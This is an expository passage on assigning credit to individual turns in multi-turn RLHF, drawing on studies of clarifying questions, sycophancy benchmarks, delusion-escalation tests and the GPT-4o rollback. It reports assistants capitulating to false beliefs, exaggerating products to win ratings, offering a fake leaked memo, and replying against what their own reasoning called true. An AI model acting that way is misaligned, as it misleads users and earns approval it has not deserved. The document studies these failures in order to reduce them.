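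AI judges have a related problem. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) collected replies that users had complained about. They had a language model revise each reply twice, once with the complaint and once without, and picked out the cases in which only the revision made with the complaint fixed the problem. A strong AI judge, which was given the user's request but not the complaint, preferred the fixed reply in only 34 per cent of these cases when a larger model had made the revisions and 54 per cent when a smaller one had. The judge tended to favour changes of style over changes of content.

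The figures for real users are rough because the researchers used another AI judgement to decide which revisions had fixed the problem, and human checks agreed with it only weakly. Agreement was good on a second set of replies, into which the researchers had inserted known errors. On that set, the judge preferred the fixed reply in 54.6 per cent of cases for the larger model and 80.9 per cent for the smaller one. The judge almost always recognised an inserted error when it compared the damaged reply directly with the original, and it had trouble mainly with errors that a model of similar ability had failed to correct without help. The user's complaint therefore contained information that the judge could not reliably get from the request and the replies.

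Hindsight labels can also be wrong, because the rater usually sees only one continuation. Don-Yehiya and colleagues mention a user who asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan. Counting the first recipe as a mistake would penalise the assistant for bad luck, unless it should have asked about diet first. An AI filter classified only 47.9 per cent of the complaints in their real conversations as ones that would apply to everyone who made the same request. A hindsight label is therefore closer to the return than to the advantage, and a developer needs several users or continuations to average out the luck.

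### How well raters can forecast

Defenders of turn labels can answer that a skilled rater doesn't need to see the rest of the conversation to judge a turn. A chess player can judge a move without playing the game to the end, and an experienced support worker knows to ask a question when a complaint is vague.

Experiments with simple games suggest that people do look ahead without being told to. In these experiments, people compare two short routes on a grid, where each move costs a point, a coin earns one and reaching the goal earns 50. The *partial return* of a route is the number of points collected along it, which corresponds to a quality label. Its *regret* is the total amount by which its moves fell short of the best ones available:

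$$\text{regret} = \sum_t \bigl[V^*(s_t) - Q^*(s_t, a_t)\bigr].$$

Here $s_t$ is the position, $a_t$ is the move, and the star means that the best possible policy makes all the later moves. Regret is therefore the negative of the advantage under perfect play, and a preference for low regret corresponds to a forecast label. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) describes two routes that each lose two points. Someone who counted only points would have no preference between them, but someone who looked ahead would choose the route with the better moves. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) found that regret described people's choices better than partial return did.

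How a developer uses the labels depends on whether they measure partial return or regret. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) point out in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* that the standard way of fine-tuning language models is compatible with both interpretations. If a label measures partial return, the developer has to assume a discount factor of 0, so that later turns count for nothing. If it measures regret, the score already includes its turn's effect on later turns.

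Developers can also influence whether people judge by partial return or by regret. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues taught one group to calculate partial return and another to calculate regret, and each group's choices moved towards the measure it had learned. Changing only the wording of the question also worked in some cases. But when people learned the method in one game and then labelled a different one, only the training in partial return carried over. The researchers suspect that calculating regret in an unfamiliar game was too tiring. A conversation has no fixed rules or point values, so forecasting its course is probably even harder.

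Even a rater who forecasts well may imagine the wrong assistant continuing the conversation. Regret assumes that the assistant acts perfectly from then on, while the advantage defined earlier assumes that it keeps following its present policy. A rater who approves of a clarifying question is probably imagining an assistant that will use the answer. If the assistant in training usually ignores answers, the forecast is right for the imagined assistant but usually wrong for the one in training.

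Forecasts are least reliable when the rater's information comes from the reply itself. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied assistants that help people choose products. They trained one model on ratings that simulated customers gave before learning how their purchase turned out, and another on ratings given after a simulation had revealed something about the result. They then recruited 200 people to use the two models. Participants had a requirement, such as 8K resolution in a television, and could learn about the products only from the assistant. They rated the service after deciding whether to buy, and again after buyers had learned whether the product met the requirement.

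| Measure | Trained on foresight ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the result (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the result (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Usefulness of the decision (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regretted the decision | 64% | 23% |

Participants gave the models similar first ratings. The model trained on foresight ratings tended to exaggerate what the products offered, and a customer who believes a television has 8K resolution expects to be happy with the purchase. Because training makes overrated replies more common, it can turn occasional forecasting errors into a consistent bias.

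The same study also contains evidence in favour of forecasts. People who used the model trained on hindsight ratings gave nearly the same average score before and after the result, and their first ratings correlated with how good their decisions were. The other model's users showed no significant correlation. People could forecast reasonably well when the assistant told them the truth. These ratings covered a short exchange rather than a single reply, but a rater who relies on one reply for the facts is in the same position. An independent source of facts would help such a rater more than general forecasting skill would.

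### Labelling a clarifying question by where it leads

Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, used hindsight to judge whether an assistant should ask or answer. They suspected that assistants rarely ask because raters compare a complete but presumptuous answer with a question that looks incomplete. For their *double-turn* labels, raters judge each response together with the exchange that follows it.

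Zhang, Knox and Choi used short factual questions that people had typed into Google. In the NQ-Open dataset, up to five annotators found an answer to each question in Wikipedia, and sometimes chose different answers because they understood the question differently. AmbigQA, a second dataset, marks which of these questions are ambiguous and adds answers for the other interpretations. The researchers treated each distinct answer as the one a particular user expected.

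For each question, the model being trained proposed six clarifying questions, and a related model supplied one direct answer. A second language model played each user in turn. It knew which answer that user expected and replied to the clarifying question accordingly. A third model then gave a final answer, and the label depended on whether this matched the expected one exactly. With $k$ users, expected answers $y_i$ and final answers $\hat{y}_i$, the score of a clarifying question $q$ is

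$$\text{score}(q) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \mathbf{1}[\hat{y}_i = y_i],$$

where the bracketed term counts 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. The score of a direct answer is the share of users whose expected answer it matches. The higher score wins, and in a tie the direct answer beats the clarifying question, so that the model doesn't learn to ask unnecessarily.

Suppose two people ask who the highest-paid football player is, one meaning soccer and the other American football. A direct answer can satisfy only one of them, so it scores at most 0.5. Asking which sport they mean can lead to the right answer for both and score 1. Asking which year they mean doesn't establish the sport. If the assistant then satisfies only one of them, that question scores 0.5, the same as a direct answer that is correct for one sport, and the tie goes to the direct answer.

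This score estimates the reply's Q-value because it averages the result over the users who might have sent the message. However, the average weights each interpretation equally, so one that few people intend counts as much as the most common one.

The researchers trained three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, using DPO on pairs of candidate replies. For comparison, they ranked the same clarifying questions with Starling, a reward model trained on 3.8 million single-turn preferences. They also tried a softer version of the double-turn label, which measured how probable the expected answer became after the user's reply. The test set had 1,960 questions, of which 1,172 were ambiguous and had an average of 3.7 answers each. The F1 scores below, out of 100, combine the share of expected answers a system found with the share of its own answers that were correct.

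| System | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers directly | 21.1 | 24.8 | 21.1 |
| Always asks, before preference training | 25.9 | 31.5 | 28.8 |
| Always asks, single-turn reward model | 28.3 | 30.9 | 29.5 |
| Always asks, double-turn labels (probability) | 27.2 | 35.9 | 31.5 |
| Always asks, double-turn labels (exact match) | 32.8 | 36.5 | 33.9 |
| Chooses whether to ask, double-turn labels (exact match) | 24.3 | 29.1 | 24.6 |

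Exact-match labels beat the single-turn reward model by 4.4 to 5.6 points. The systems that always ask all used the same separate model to answer after the clarification, so the differences between these systems come from their questions. When the researchers merged the asking and answering models into one, the scores fell by 1.9 to 4.1 points.

Some of the gains must come from something other than seeing the next turn. The double-turn labels used the expected answers, while the reward model judged the questions without them and had no special training for this task. A fairer test would give single-turn raters the same information about what users wanted. The improvement over the reward model was also larger on unambiguous questions (6.7 to 7.3 points) than on ambiguous ones (2.5 to 5.0). Zhang, Knox and Choi take this as a sign that clarifying questions help models find correct answers in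 general. But the simulated user, which had the expected answer, may instead have given hints. The researchers discarded replies that contained the answer, but the remaining replies could still have hinted strongly at it.

The last system in the table had to decide when to ask. With Llama 2 it answered 44 per cent of questions directly, and it was right about when to do so 61.9 per cent of the time, compared with 55.4 per cent for a random choice at the same rate. A separate model trained only to recognise ambiguous questions agreed better with the human labels of ambiguity, at 59.0 per cent against 53.7, but using that model's decisions gave a slightly lower F1 score than using the system's own, 23.9 against 24.3. The researchers attribute this to double-turn training, which also teaches a model not to ask when it couldn't use the answer. The difference is small, but it is what one would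 expect given that credit depends on later replies.

Zhang, Knox and Choi designed the scheme so that human annotators could use it, but they tested it only with simulated users. The scheme also stops after one clarification. This is reasonable for short factual questions, which the next answer settles, but less so for a tutor's hint or an opening offer, whose effects may appear many turns later.

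### When both replies share one history

Because both replies in a comparison answer the same history, even a rater who forecasts perfectly never considers whether the conversation should have reached that point.

The reason is that predicted preferences depend only on the gap between two scores. Adding any number $f(h)$ to the scores of both replies $A$ and $B$ to a history $h$ leaves the gap unchanged:

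$$[r(h,A) + f(h)] - [r(h,B) + f(h)] = r(h,A) - r(h,B).$$

The number can be different for every history, and more comparisons within histories won't reveal it. The labels can show that one reply is better than another at turn 6, but not whether the situation at turn 6 is good or bad. A developer therefore can't safely compare scores from different histories, or add up a conversation's turn scores to measure the whole conversation.

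In the paint conversation, the assistant's sixth reply added a roller and a tray to the shopping list. A rater would probably have preferred this reply to one that added only a roller, even though neither would have corrected the main mistake, which left the user with enough paint for only one coat.

Shani and colleagues avoid this limit by changing what each reply is compared with. They define the Q-value as the probability that a conversation continuing from the reply will be preferred to one that another policy conducts from the beginning, which may never pass through the same history. If the user is about to leave with too little paint, every reply that ignores the problem can get a low score, because a conversation without the mistake would be preferred.

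Comparisons within a history can still be useful. Shani and colleagues prove that using these long-term values to improve the policy's choices at each history also improves whole conversations. Ordinary Q-values have the same property. If raters compared replies at every history the assistant reaches, and correctly took the whole future into account, they would favour a reply at turn 4 that changed the quantity of paint, and nobody would need turn 6 to find the mistake. The limit is a problem when raters judge only immediate quality, or when the labels cover different histories from the ones the assistant produces. In the paint conversation, a developer could have perfect labels for the fifth and sixth replies but no evidence that the fourth should have been different.

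## Failures that build up over many turns

In the paint conversation, the mistakes came only a turn or two before the result. In other conversations, the harm appears a dozen turns after the replies that made it likely. A *delayed failure* is a harm that appears some turns after the replies that led to it.

Delayed failures take two main forms. In *gradual escalation*, each reply takes the conversation slightly further in a harmful direction. *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, by Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, describes a test in which a simulated user discussed a vaccine conspiracy theory with ChatGPT-4o. After a long exchange about cold storage and vial labels, the assistant offered to write a fictional whistleblower's memo about tampering. It later said the memo read like a real internal leak and offered to add a fake company denial, which was only a small step beyond its earlier offer.

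In *capitulation*, the assistant abandons a correct or safe position because the user keeps pressing. This is a kind of *sycophancy*, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear instead of the truth.

An assistant can change its mind because of new evidence rather than because it has capitulated. *FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a team leader who thinks a colleague missed a deadline on purpose. The assistant says that a missed deadline doesn't prove intent. If the user then demands support without offering new evidence, the assistant should keep its view. If the user produces a verified message in which the colleague admits to missing the deadline on purpose, the assistant should change its view. A developer who counts every reversal as a failure would penalise the assistant for taking in new information.

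### The twenty-turn concession example

A user believes that a relative's property fund can't lose money, and keeps insisting on this throughout a twenty-turn conversation. In its first five replies, the assistant says that any fund can lose money, a little more gently each time. In its sixth, it half-concedes that this fund may be an exception. Over the next eight replies, it gradually adopts the user's belief. The user then mentions a plan to borrow against the family home to invest, and in its fifteenth reply the assistant explains how such loans work without objecting. It helps with the paperwork in the next four replies and endorses the plan in the twentieth.

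Each reply looks only slightly worse than the one before. Suppose each reply scores 0.2 points lower than the last on the scale that reward models use to predict preferences. A rater comparing two consecutive replies would prefer the earlier one only 55 per cent of the time. But the gap between the first reply and the twentieth is 3.8 points, so a rater would prefer the first 98 per cent of the time.

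The return is 0 if the assistant endorses the plan and 1 if it doesn't. The assistant always corrects the user in its first five replies. At turn 6 it holds firm three times out of four, and when it does, the user drops the idea. If it half-concedes, then at each turn from 7 to 14 it has about a one-in-twenty chance of taking the concession back. At turn 15 it objects to the loan one time in three, and at turn 20 it declines to endorse the plan one time in ten. Any of these recoveries leads to a safe ending. We can calculate the values and advantages for the conversation that failed by working backwards from the end.

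| Turn | What the assistant does | Value before the reply | Advantage of each reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | Corrects the belief, more and more gently | 0.9 | 0 |
| 6 | Half-concedes | 0.9 | −0.3 |
| 7–14 | Strengthens the concession a little each time | Falls from 0.6 to 0.425 | −0.025 |
| 15 | Explains the loan without objecting | 0.4 | −0.3 |
| 16–19 | Helps with the paperwork | 0.1 | 0 |
| 20 | Endorses the plan | 0.1 | −0.1 |

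The advantages add up to −0.9, the whole drop from the starting value to the return. There is no chance term because the user always reacts the same way to a given reply.

### Why labels on single turns miss the drift

If a rater compared each of the assistant's replies with an alternative exactly as firm as its previous reply, and the actual reply always scored 0.2 points lower, the rater would pick the firmer alternative 55 per cent of the time. A majority of five independent raters would pick it only 59 per cent of the time. A developer who reviewed only replies that scored a full point below the previous one would review none of these, although the total fall is nearly four points.

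The rater's standard can also shift as the conversation goes on. By turn 15, the assistant has been describing the fund as safe for several turns, so a clear explanation of home loans looks helpful, though it would have looked reckless as a reply to the user's first message. If the rater judges a reply by whether it follows sensibly from the history, each earlier concession makes the next one easier to accept.

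A fixed standard can prevent this. *SPINE*, a benchmark for capitulation (Tang, Wei and colleagues, 2026), gave an AI judge the user's false belief and the correct position in advance. The judge saw only the current exchange and scored each reply from 0 to 4 for how firmly it held the correct position, so earlier concessions couldn't lower the standard. This works in a test where someone has already written down the correct position, but a developer labelling ordinary conversations often doesn't know which of the user's beliefs will matter.

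Pairwise labels are also weak because both replies continue the same history and may both have drifted. At turn 20 of the example, the assistant endorses the plan 90 per cent of the time, so two sampled replies will both endorse it 81 per cent of the time. The rater can then only pick the better endorsement, perhaps one that reminds the user to compare interest rates, and training makes that reply more probable. Both replies let the loan pass 44 per cent of the time at turn 15, and both half-concede only 6 per cent of the time at turn 6. Pairs at turn 6 are therefore much more likely to include a sound reply, but the rater sees little difference between the two replies at that point.

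Holding firm at turn 6, rather than politely half-conceding, raises the chance of a safe ending from 0.6 to 1. The two replies therefore have very different Q-values, even though they differ little in quality. To recognize this, a rater would have to predict that the half-concession could lead the assistant, fourteen turns later, to endorse a loan the user hasn't mentioned yet.

### Which turn is to blame

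The twentieth reply has an advantage of only −0.1, because by then the assistant was already 90 per cent likely to endorse the plan. Someone reading the transcript would probably still blame that reply, because it contains the harmful advice. The first concession and the missed chance at turn 15 each get −0.3. The eight small steps between them get −0.2 in total, though none would stand out to a rater. Uniform credit would give each of the twenty replies −0.9, including the five that corrected the user.

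These figures depend on how well the assistant recovers. If it learned to object to the loan nine times out of ten, the starting value would rise to 0.985. The advantage would then be only −0.045 for half-conceding at turn 6 and −0.81 for failing to object at turn 15. With the same transcript and the same harm, most of the blame would move from the first concession to the last good chance to recover.

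For training, it is more useful to know where a small improvement would help most. Suppose the assistant becomes one percentage point more likely to give the sound reply at just one of these turns.

| Turn improved by one percentage point | Share of conversations that reach it | Gain in safe endings (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| 6: hold firm | All | 0.40 |
| 15: object to the loan | 1 in 6 | 0.15 |
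| 20: decline to endorse the plan | 1 in 9 | 0.11 |

The gain is greatest at turn 6 because every conversation passes through that turn. A single reply changes the outcome most at turn 20, but only one in nine conversations gets there with the assistant still going along with the user. Still, if the assistant always declined at turn 20, it would never endorse the plan, however badly it handled the earlier turns.

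The calculation also can't account for anything the return doesn't measure. A user who hears a refusal at turn 20, after fourteen turns of growing agreement, may borrow the money anyway, and the conversation would still count as a success under this return. A developer who cares about that risk has to penalize the misleading replies separately, which would add to the blame for turns 6 to 14.

### How often assistants give way

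*Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn Dialogues* (Hong, Byun and colleagues, 2025) introduced SYCON-Bench, a benchmark that records when an assistant changes sides. It has 500 prompts, each with five user messages. The assistant should defend an assigned side of a debate in 100 prompts, challenge a stereotype implied by the user's question in 200, and correct a false assumption in the other 200. GPT-4o judges whether each reply takes the expected position.

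The *turn of flip* is the first turn at which the assistant departs from the expected position, averaged over conversations. The *number of flips* counts how often it changes sides. If $y_i^{(t)}$ is 1 when reply $t$ in conversation $i$ takes the expected position and 0 when it doesn't, the two measures are

$$\text{ToF} = \mathbb{E}_i\bigl[\min\{t : y_i^{(t)} = 0\}\bigr], \qquad \text{NoF} = \mathbb{E}_i\Bigl[\sum_{t=2}^{5} \mathbf{1}\bigl[y_i^{(t)} \ne y_i^{(t-1)}\bigr]\Bigr].$$

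Some reported averages for turn of flip are below 1, so the count evidently starts at 0, and a score near 5 means the assistant almost never gave way.

The debates best isolate the effect of pressure because the simulated user repeats the same sentence of disagreement four times and never offers an argument. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, had an average turn of flip of 0.83 and changed sides an average of 2.63 times out of a possible four. The 72-billion-parameter version had a turn of flip of 4.90 and changed sides 0.02 times. GPT-4o's turn of flip was 4.67 in debates, but 2.92 on false assumptions and 1.23 on stereotypes.

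The two measures are more useful for assigning credit when combined. If an assistant rarely returns to its position after giving way, the first flip largely determines the outcome and deserves most of the blame. If it changes sides at more than half of its opportunities, as the small Qwen model did, one flip is weak evidence of its final position. Hong and colleagues reported the number of flips only for debates, because changes of position in the other two settings were harder to interpret.

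The evidence that fine-tuning causes capitulation is mixed. Hong and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning amplifies sycophancy. In five of the six model pairs they tested on stereotypes, the version fine-tuned as an assistant gave way sooner than the base model. On false assumptions, however, the fine-tuned version took longer to give way in four of the six pairs.

Five turns are too few to show how a twenty-turn conversation might fail. Tang and colleagues therefore replaced the fixed messages with a language model that plays a mistaken user and responds to the assistant for up to 25 turns. They used 100 false assumptions and 100 questions based on stereotypes. An assistant *collapses* when it states the false belief or stereotype in its own voice as a general truth. The table gives the percentage of conversations in which the assistant had collapsed by each turn.

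| Model | False assumption, turn 5 | Turn 10 | Turn 25 | Stereotype, turn 5 | Turn 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25 | 45 | 65 | 0 | 20 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42 | 62 | 74 | 9 | 21 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50 | 76 | 92 | 30 | 55 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51 | 93 | 97 | 41 | 62 |

The figures for false assumptions include the 2 to 8 per cent of cases in which the model's first answer already failed to state the correct position. Claude Sonnet 5 was also the judge, which may have affected its own results. A person who checked 100 of the judge's decisions agreed with 88 of them.

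Short tests miss many of these failures. But a cumulative rate can't fall as a conversation continues, so the table doesn't show that earlier turns made the assistant more likely to fail later. A better measure is the share of conversations without an earlier failure that fail in each block of five turns. For GPT-5.6 Terra on false assumptions, this share was 25 per cent in the first block, then 27, 15, 11 and 17 per cent. In all four models it was lower after turn 10 than in turns 6 to 10. The failures therefore seem to come more from repeated chances to fail than from a rising risk at each turn. The comparison isn't conclusive, because the items on which a model is weakest drop out first, which could hide a rising risk on the others.

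Tang and colleagues also found that a falling score didn't reliably predict a collapse. In one conversation, the user insisted that traffic lights detect cars by weight. DeepSeek V4 Pro correctly explained that the sensors detect metal and still held that position firmly at turn 9, but at turn 12 it agreed with the user. Capitulation therefore doesn't always follow a smooth decline like the one in the twenty-turn example. A label on turn 12 would easily catch a collapse this sudden, because the reply differs so much from a sound one.

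In the traffic-light conversation, the model wrote in its reasoning trace, the text it produces before replying, that agreeing would be a lie. It planned a correction there but left it out of the reply. Four of the tested models produced readable traces, which still contained the correct position in 50 to 89 per cent of the collapses examined, depending on the model and the type of question. When the trace still contains the correct position, the assistant has a better reply available, so even a late turn can be a chance to recover.

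*FIGS* uses less relentless simulated users. Pulipaka and colleagues wrote 500 scenarios about everyday matters such as work, health and family. In each scenario, the user sends five messages, the assistant replies to each, and an AI judge then scores the whole transcript. On the 390 scenarios designed to provoke sycophancy, the failure rates of eight recent models ranged from 26.2 per cent (Grok 4.6) to 64.4 per cent (Gemini 3.8 Flash), with GPT-6 Astra at 27.4 per cent. These rates aren't estimates for ordinary use, because the researchers built each scenario twice and preferred a version on which DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, one of the eight models, had failed.

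The paper reports that 94 per cent of the cited failures came after the first reply, and concludes that sycophancy builds over turns. With five replies, an even spread would already put 80 per cent of failures after the first, so there is some build-up, but less than it first appears. An instruction to put accuracy first cut Gemini's failure rate to 7.4 per cent. But on the 110 scenarios that test whether an assistant acknowledges the user's feelings, its failure rate rose from 5.5 to 41.8 per cent. A developer who penalises only concessions may therefore get an assistant that is accurate but doesn't acknowledge users' feelings.

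### Pushback from real users

Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) draws on a random sample of a million real conversations with its assistant, Claude, from March and April 2026. An automatic classifier picked out about 38,000 in which people asked what they should do in their own lives. A second classifier found sycophantic behaviour in 9 per cent of these, but in 25 per cent of those about relationships and 38 per cent of those about spirituality. The rate was 18 per cent when the user pushed back and 9 per cent when they didn't.

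This fits the idea that pressure leads the assistant to give in, but the figures don't show whether the pushback came before the sycophancy. Topic may explain part of the difference, because people pushed back more often in conversations about relationships (21 per cent, against an average of 15 per cent elsewhere), and sycophancy was also more common there. The transcripts end before anyone acts on the advice, so they can't be used to measure how much harm followed.

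Anthropic then built artificial conversations about relationships from the patterns of pushback it had seen. Claude wrote two replies to each, and another copy of Claude graded them against Anthropic's written principles for Claude's behaviour. To test the new models, Anthropic took real conversations in which earlier versions had been sycophantic. Each new model continued from the middle of a conversation, as if it had written the earlier replies. Anthropic expected this to be difficult because Claude tries to stay consistent within a conversation. The test measures how well a model recovers after it has drifted, and in the example, the blame the first concession deserves depends on that recovery.

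Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6 when discussing relationships, and less often on other topics too. These results suggest that judging single replies can help reduce capitulation if the conversation histories include pressure and the grader has a fixed standard. But much else changed between the two versions, and Anthropic doesn't claim that the new training data caused the drop.

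### Escalation over twenty turns

Kirgis and colleagues studied escalation as well as flattery. They took 14 opening messages about conspiracy theories, mania, psychosis and pseudoscience, and had the language model Kimi K2 play the user for 20 turns. They ran each opening with ChatGPT-4o and ChatGPT-5, through both the ordinary chat interface and the API that software developers use. This gave 56 conversations and 1,120 replies. Two research assistants and GPT-5 graded every reply for four harmful behaviours, including escalation and reinforcing delusions, and four protective ones, such as pushing back and suggesting outside help.

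In the chat interface, ChatGPT-4o showed about three times as much harmful behaviour per turn as ChatGPT-5, after weighting for severity. ChatGPT-4o showed nearly twice as much through the API as in the chat interface. ChatGPT-5 showed less through the API, but the difference was smaller. A developer who samples continuations through an API may therefore be estimating values for an assistant that behaves differently from the one people use.

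In the chat interface, ChatGPT-4o and ChatGPT-5 suggested outside help about equally often over a whole conversation, but at different times. ChatGPT-4o did so most at turn 4 and less and less afterwards, while ChatGPT-5 did so rarely at first and most often near the end. Adding up the turn scores would give both models about the same total, even though ChatGPT-5's pattern is much better for a user who is getting worse.

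The study also shows that turn-by-turn grading can detect drift when graders look for specific behaviours. But the grades were noisy, since the two human graders' scores had a correlation of only 0.41 across the eight behaviours, and each agreed more closely with GPT-5 than with the other human. The main results were the same with each grader.

Fourteen conversations per condition is a small sample, and the researchers hadn't checked the simulated user against real ones. In one conversation, the simulated user reported calling a crisis line, riding in an ambulance and arriving at hospital, apparently while typing the whole time, and ChatGPT-5 went along with this. The models also changed quickly. In an earlier test through the API, in August 2025, ChatGPT-5 showed about ten times as much harmful behaviour as protective behaviour. In October the ratio was roughly reversed.

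### The GPT-4o rollback

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it had made the model sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the company's account. The rollout began on 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday the 27th, the company could see that the model was validating users' doubts, fuelling anger and urging impulsive actions. It changed the model's system prompt that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, a process that took about a day.

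The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's replies. Each rating labels a single turn, and a user can give it before learning whether the advice was any good. OpenAI says these ratings are often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but they can favour agreeable replies. It believes the changes in the update together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give long-term satisfaction much more weight.

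OpenAI's account is good evidence that a change in the mix of rewards can make an assistant noticeably more sycophantic, and that a developer can miss it. It doesn't establish how much of the sycophancy came from the ratings, because the same update included newer data and changes to memory, and OpenAI reports no comparison with a model trained without the ratings. OpenAI describes its explanation as an early assessment.

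OpenAI also doesn't say at which turns the behaviour appeared, and a model can flatter a user in its first reply, so the failures may not have been delayed. A rating collected later might not have prevented the behaviour. Before the launch, OpenAI looked at how a small group of users used and rated the model, and the results were positive. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy and went ahead.

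### Decline with length

Assistants can also do worse in long conversations without any earlier reply being at fault. *TURNWISE* (Graf, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2026) measured this by giving a model the same request twice, once on its own and once at the end of a conversation with up to eight user messages. The earlier messages were on related topics, but the last request made sense without them. Nobody pressed the model to change its mind, and another model had written the earlier replies. An AI judge then chose between the two answers.

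If the earlier conversation made no difference, each answer would win half the time. The answer given within the conversation won only 40.2 per cent of the time for GPT-5 Chat and 47.6 per cent for GPT-5.2, and nine of the ten models tested were below 50 per cent. Some of this may be due to the judge's preference for longer answers, which this comparison doesn't correct for. A second comparison, against fixed answers from GPT-4, did correct for length. In that comparison, GPT-5 Chat won 88.5 per cent of the time on single requests and 83.5 per cent in conversations, while GPT-5.2 fell only from 83.5 to 82.1 per cent.

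When a model does worse only because the conversation is long, no earlier turn is at fault. If every possible reply at turn 6 would have made the conversation equally long, the harm from length lowers all their Q-values by the same amount and cancels out of the advantage. An unnecessary question is an exception, because it adds a turn. Graf and colleagues fine-tuned a small open model on 10,000 artificial multi-turn conversations and raised its win rate against its own single-turn answers from 30.1 to 42.9 per cent, without having to work out which earlier reply had caused a failure.

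A researcher can tell the two problems apart by replacing the assistant's earlier replies with good ones of similar length and regenerating the last reply. If the failure disappears, something in the earlier replies contributed to it. If it remains, length or the user's messages are more likely causes. Both problems can occur in the same conversation. Graf and colleagues found that weaker earlier replies changed the scores, and they cite *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) as evidence that earlier turns can make a final response worse.

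In August 2025, OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* that safeguards can be less reliable in long interactions, where parts of the model's safety training may degrade. For example, ChatGPT may correctly suggest a hotline when someone first mentions suicide, but after many messages it might give an answer that goes against the safeguards. OpenAI's public statements don't establish the cause, which could be the conversation's length, even without any mistake in the earlier replies, or a series of small concessions.

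Sometimes warning signs build up in the user's messages while the assistant's replies stay the same. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* points out that a message can seem harmless alone but worrying as part of a pattern. A rater who sees only the latest exchange would approve an ordinary answer to such a message, but might not after reading the whole history. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes training the model to use earlier signs. In the company's own tests of long conversations, safe responses improved by 50 per cent in cases of suicide and self-harm and by 16 per cent in cases of possible harm to others. OpenAI doesn't give the starting rates, so the figures don't show how often the model still fails.

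## Judgements of whole conversations

Someone who reads the whole conversation about the property fund can see the drift that a rater comparing single replies would miss. In trajectory-level feedback, a judge either scores a finished conversation, for example 1 for success and 0 for failure, or compares two finished conversations and chooses the better one.

Neither kind of judgement identifies the replies that made the difference. Ma, Kong and colleagues (2025), who developed *SDPO* to train models in social situations such as negotiation, point out that even error-free replies then count as bad if they belong to the worse conversation. The other speaker may also be responsible for the difference. If one simulated buyer readily accepts a high price and another refuses it, the first seller looks more skilful even if both sellers wrote equally good replies.

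Credit is easier to assign when the two conversations share a beginning. If they are identical for the first five turns, the difference in outcome must come from something later, whereas it could come from any turn if they diverge at the first reply.

### Giving every turn the same credit

Uniform credit gives every turn the same credit, regardless of which reply was responsible for the outcome. In the ask-or-guess example, every turn gets +0.4 if the conversation succeeds and −0.6 if it fails, even when the assistant was right to ask. GRPO does much the same when a developer gives it one score per conversation, but it uses a group average instead of the starting value.

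*TRACE* (2026), a paper on agents that answer questions by searching, gives five examples of failed runs in which uniform credit goes wrong. In each one, the agent had found enough evidence for a fixed reference model to give the correct answer a fairly high probability, and then one more tool call undid this. Uniform credit penalises the searches that found the evidence as heavily as that call. Five examples are too few to show how common the pattern is.

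Averaging over many conversations corrects the error, as long as the current policy produced them. Conversations that begin with a question succeed 80 per cent of the time, so the average uniform credit for asking is 0.8 × 0.4 − 0.2 × 0.6 = +0.2, which equals the advantage of asking.

| Reply | Average uniform credit | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Ask | +0.2 | +0.2 |
| Guess | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| Use the user's answer | +0.4 | +0.2 |
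| Ignore the user's answer | −0.4 | −0.6 |

At the second turn, uniform credit is 0.2 too high for both replies because it compares the result with the starting value of 0.6, although the question has already raised the value to 0.8. The extra 0.2 belongs to the first reply. *RTPO* (2026) makes the general point that two conversations that begin with the same request may be in very different situations by a later turn, so a score for the whole conversation mixes the effect of that turn with what happened before it and with later chance events.

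On average, though, the extra 0.2 does no harm. The probabilities of all the possible replies to a history add up to 1, so training can't make every one of them more probable. Only the gap between using the answer and ignoring it matters, and this gap is 0.8 in both columns. In symbols, the average change to the policy is proportional to

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\Bigl[\sum_t (G - b)\,\nabla \log \pi(y_t \mid h_t)\Bigr],$$

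where $G$ is the conversation's return, $b$ is the number that training subtracts from it, and $\nabla \log \pi(y_t \mid h_t)$ is the direction in which to adjust the model's parameters to make reply $y_t$ more probable. At any history, these directions average to zero over the replies the policy might give. Any amount that depends only on the history therefore drops out of the average.

### The cost in noise

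Credit may be right on average even when the credit from any one conversation is mostly noise. Pan and Schölkopf show that a conversation's return minus its starting value is the sum of all its advantages and all its luck. Uniform credit gives every turn this whole sum, although only one term in it is that turn's advantage.

Variance, the average squared distance from the mean, is a convenient measure of this because the variances of these terms add up. In the ask-or-guess example, the return has a variance of 0.24. The choice between asking and guessing accounts for 0.04 of this, the choice between using and ignoring the answer for 0.06, and chance for the remaining 0.14. So only a sixth of the variance in the first reply's uniform credit comes from that reply.

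In a conversation with $T$ turns, the average turn can account for at most $1/T$ of the variance, or 5 per cent for twenty turns. The number of conversations needed to detect the effect of a typical turn therefore grows at least in proportion to $T$.

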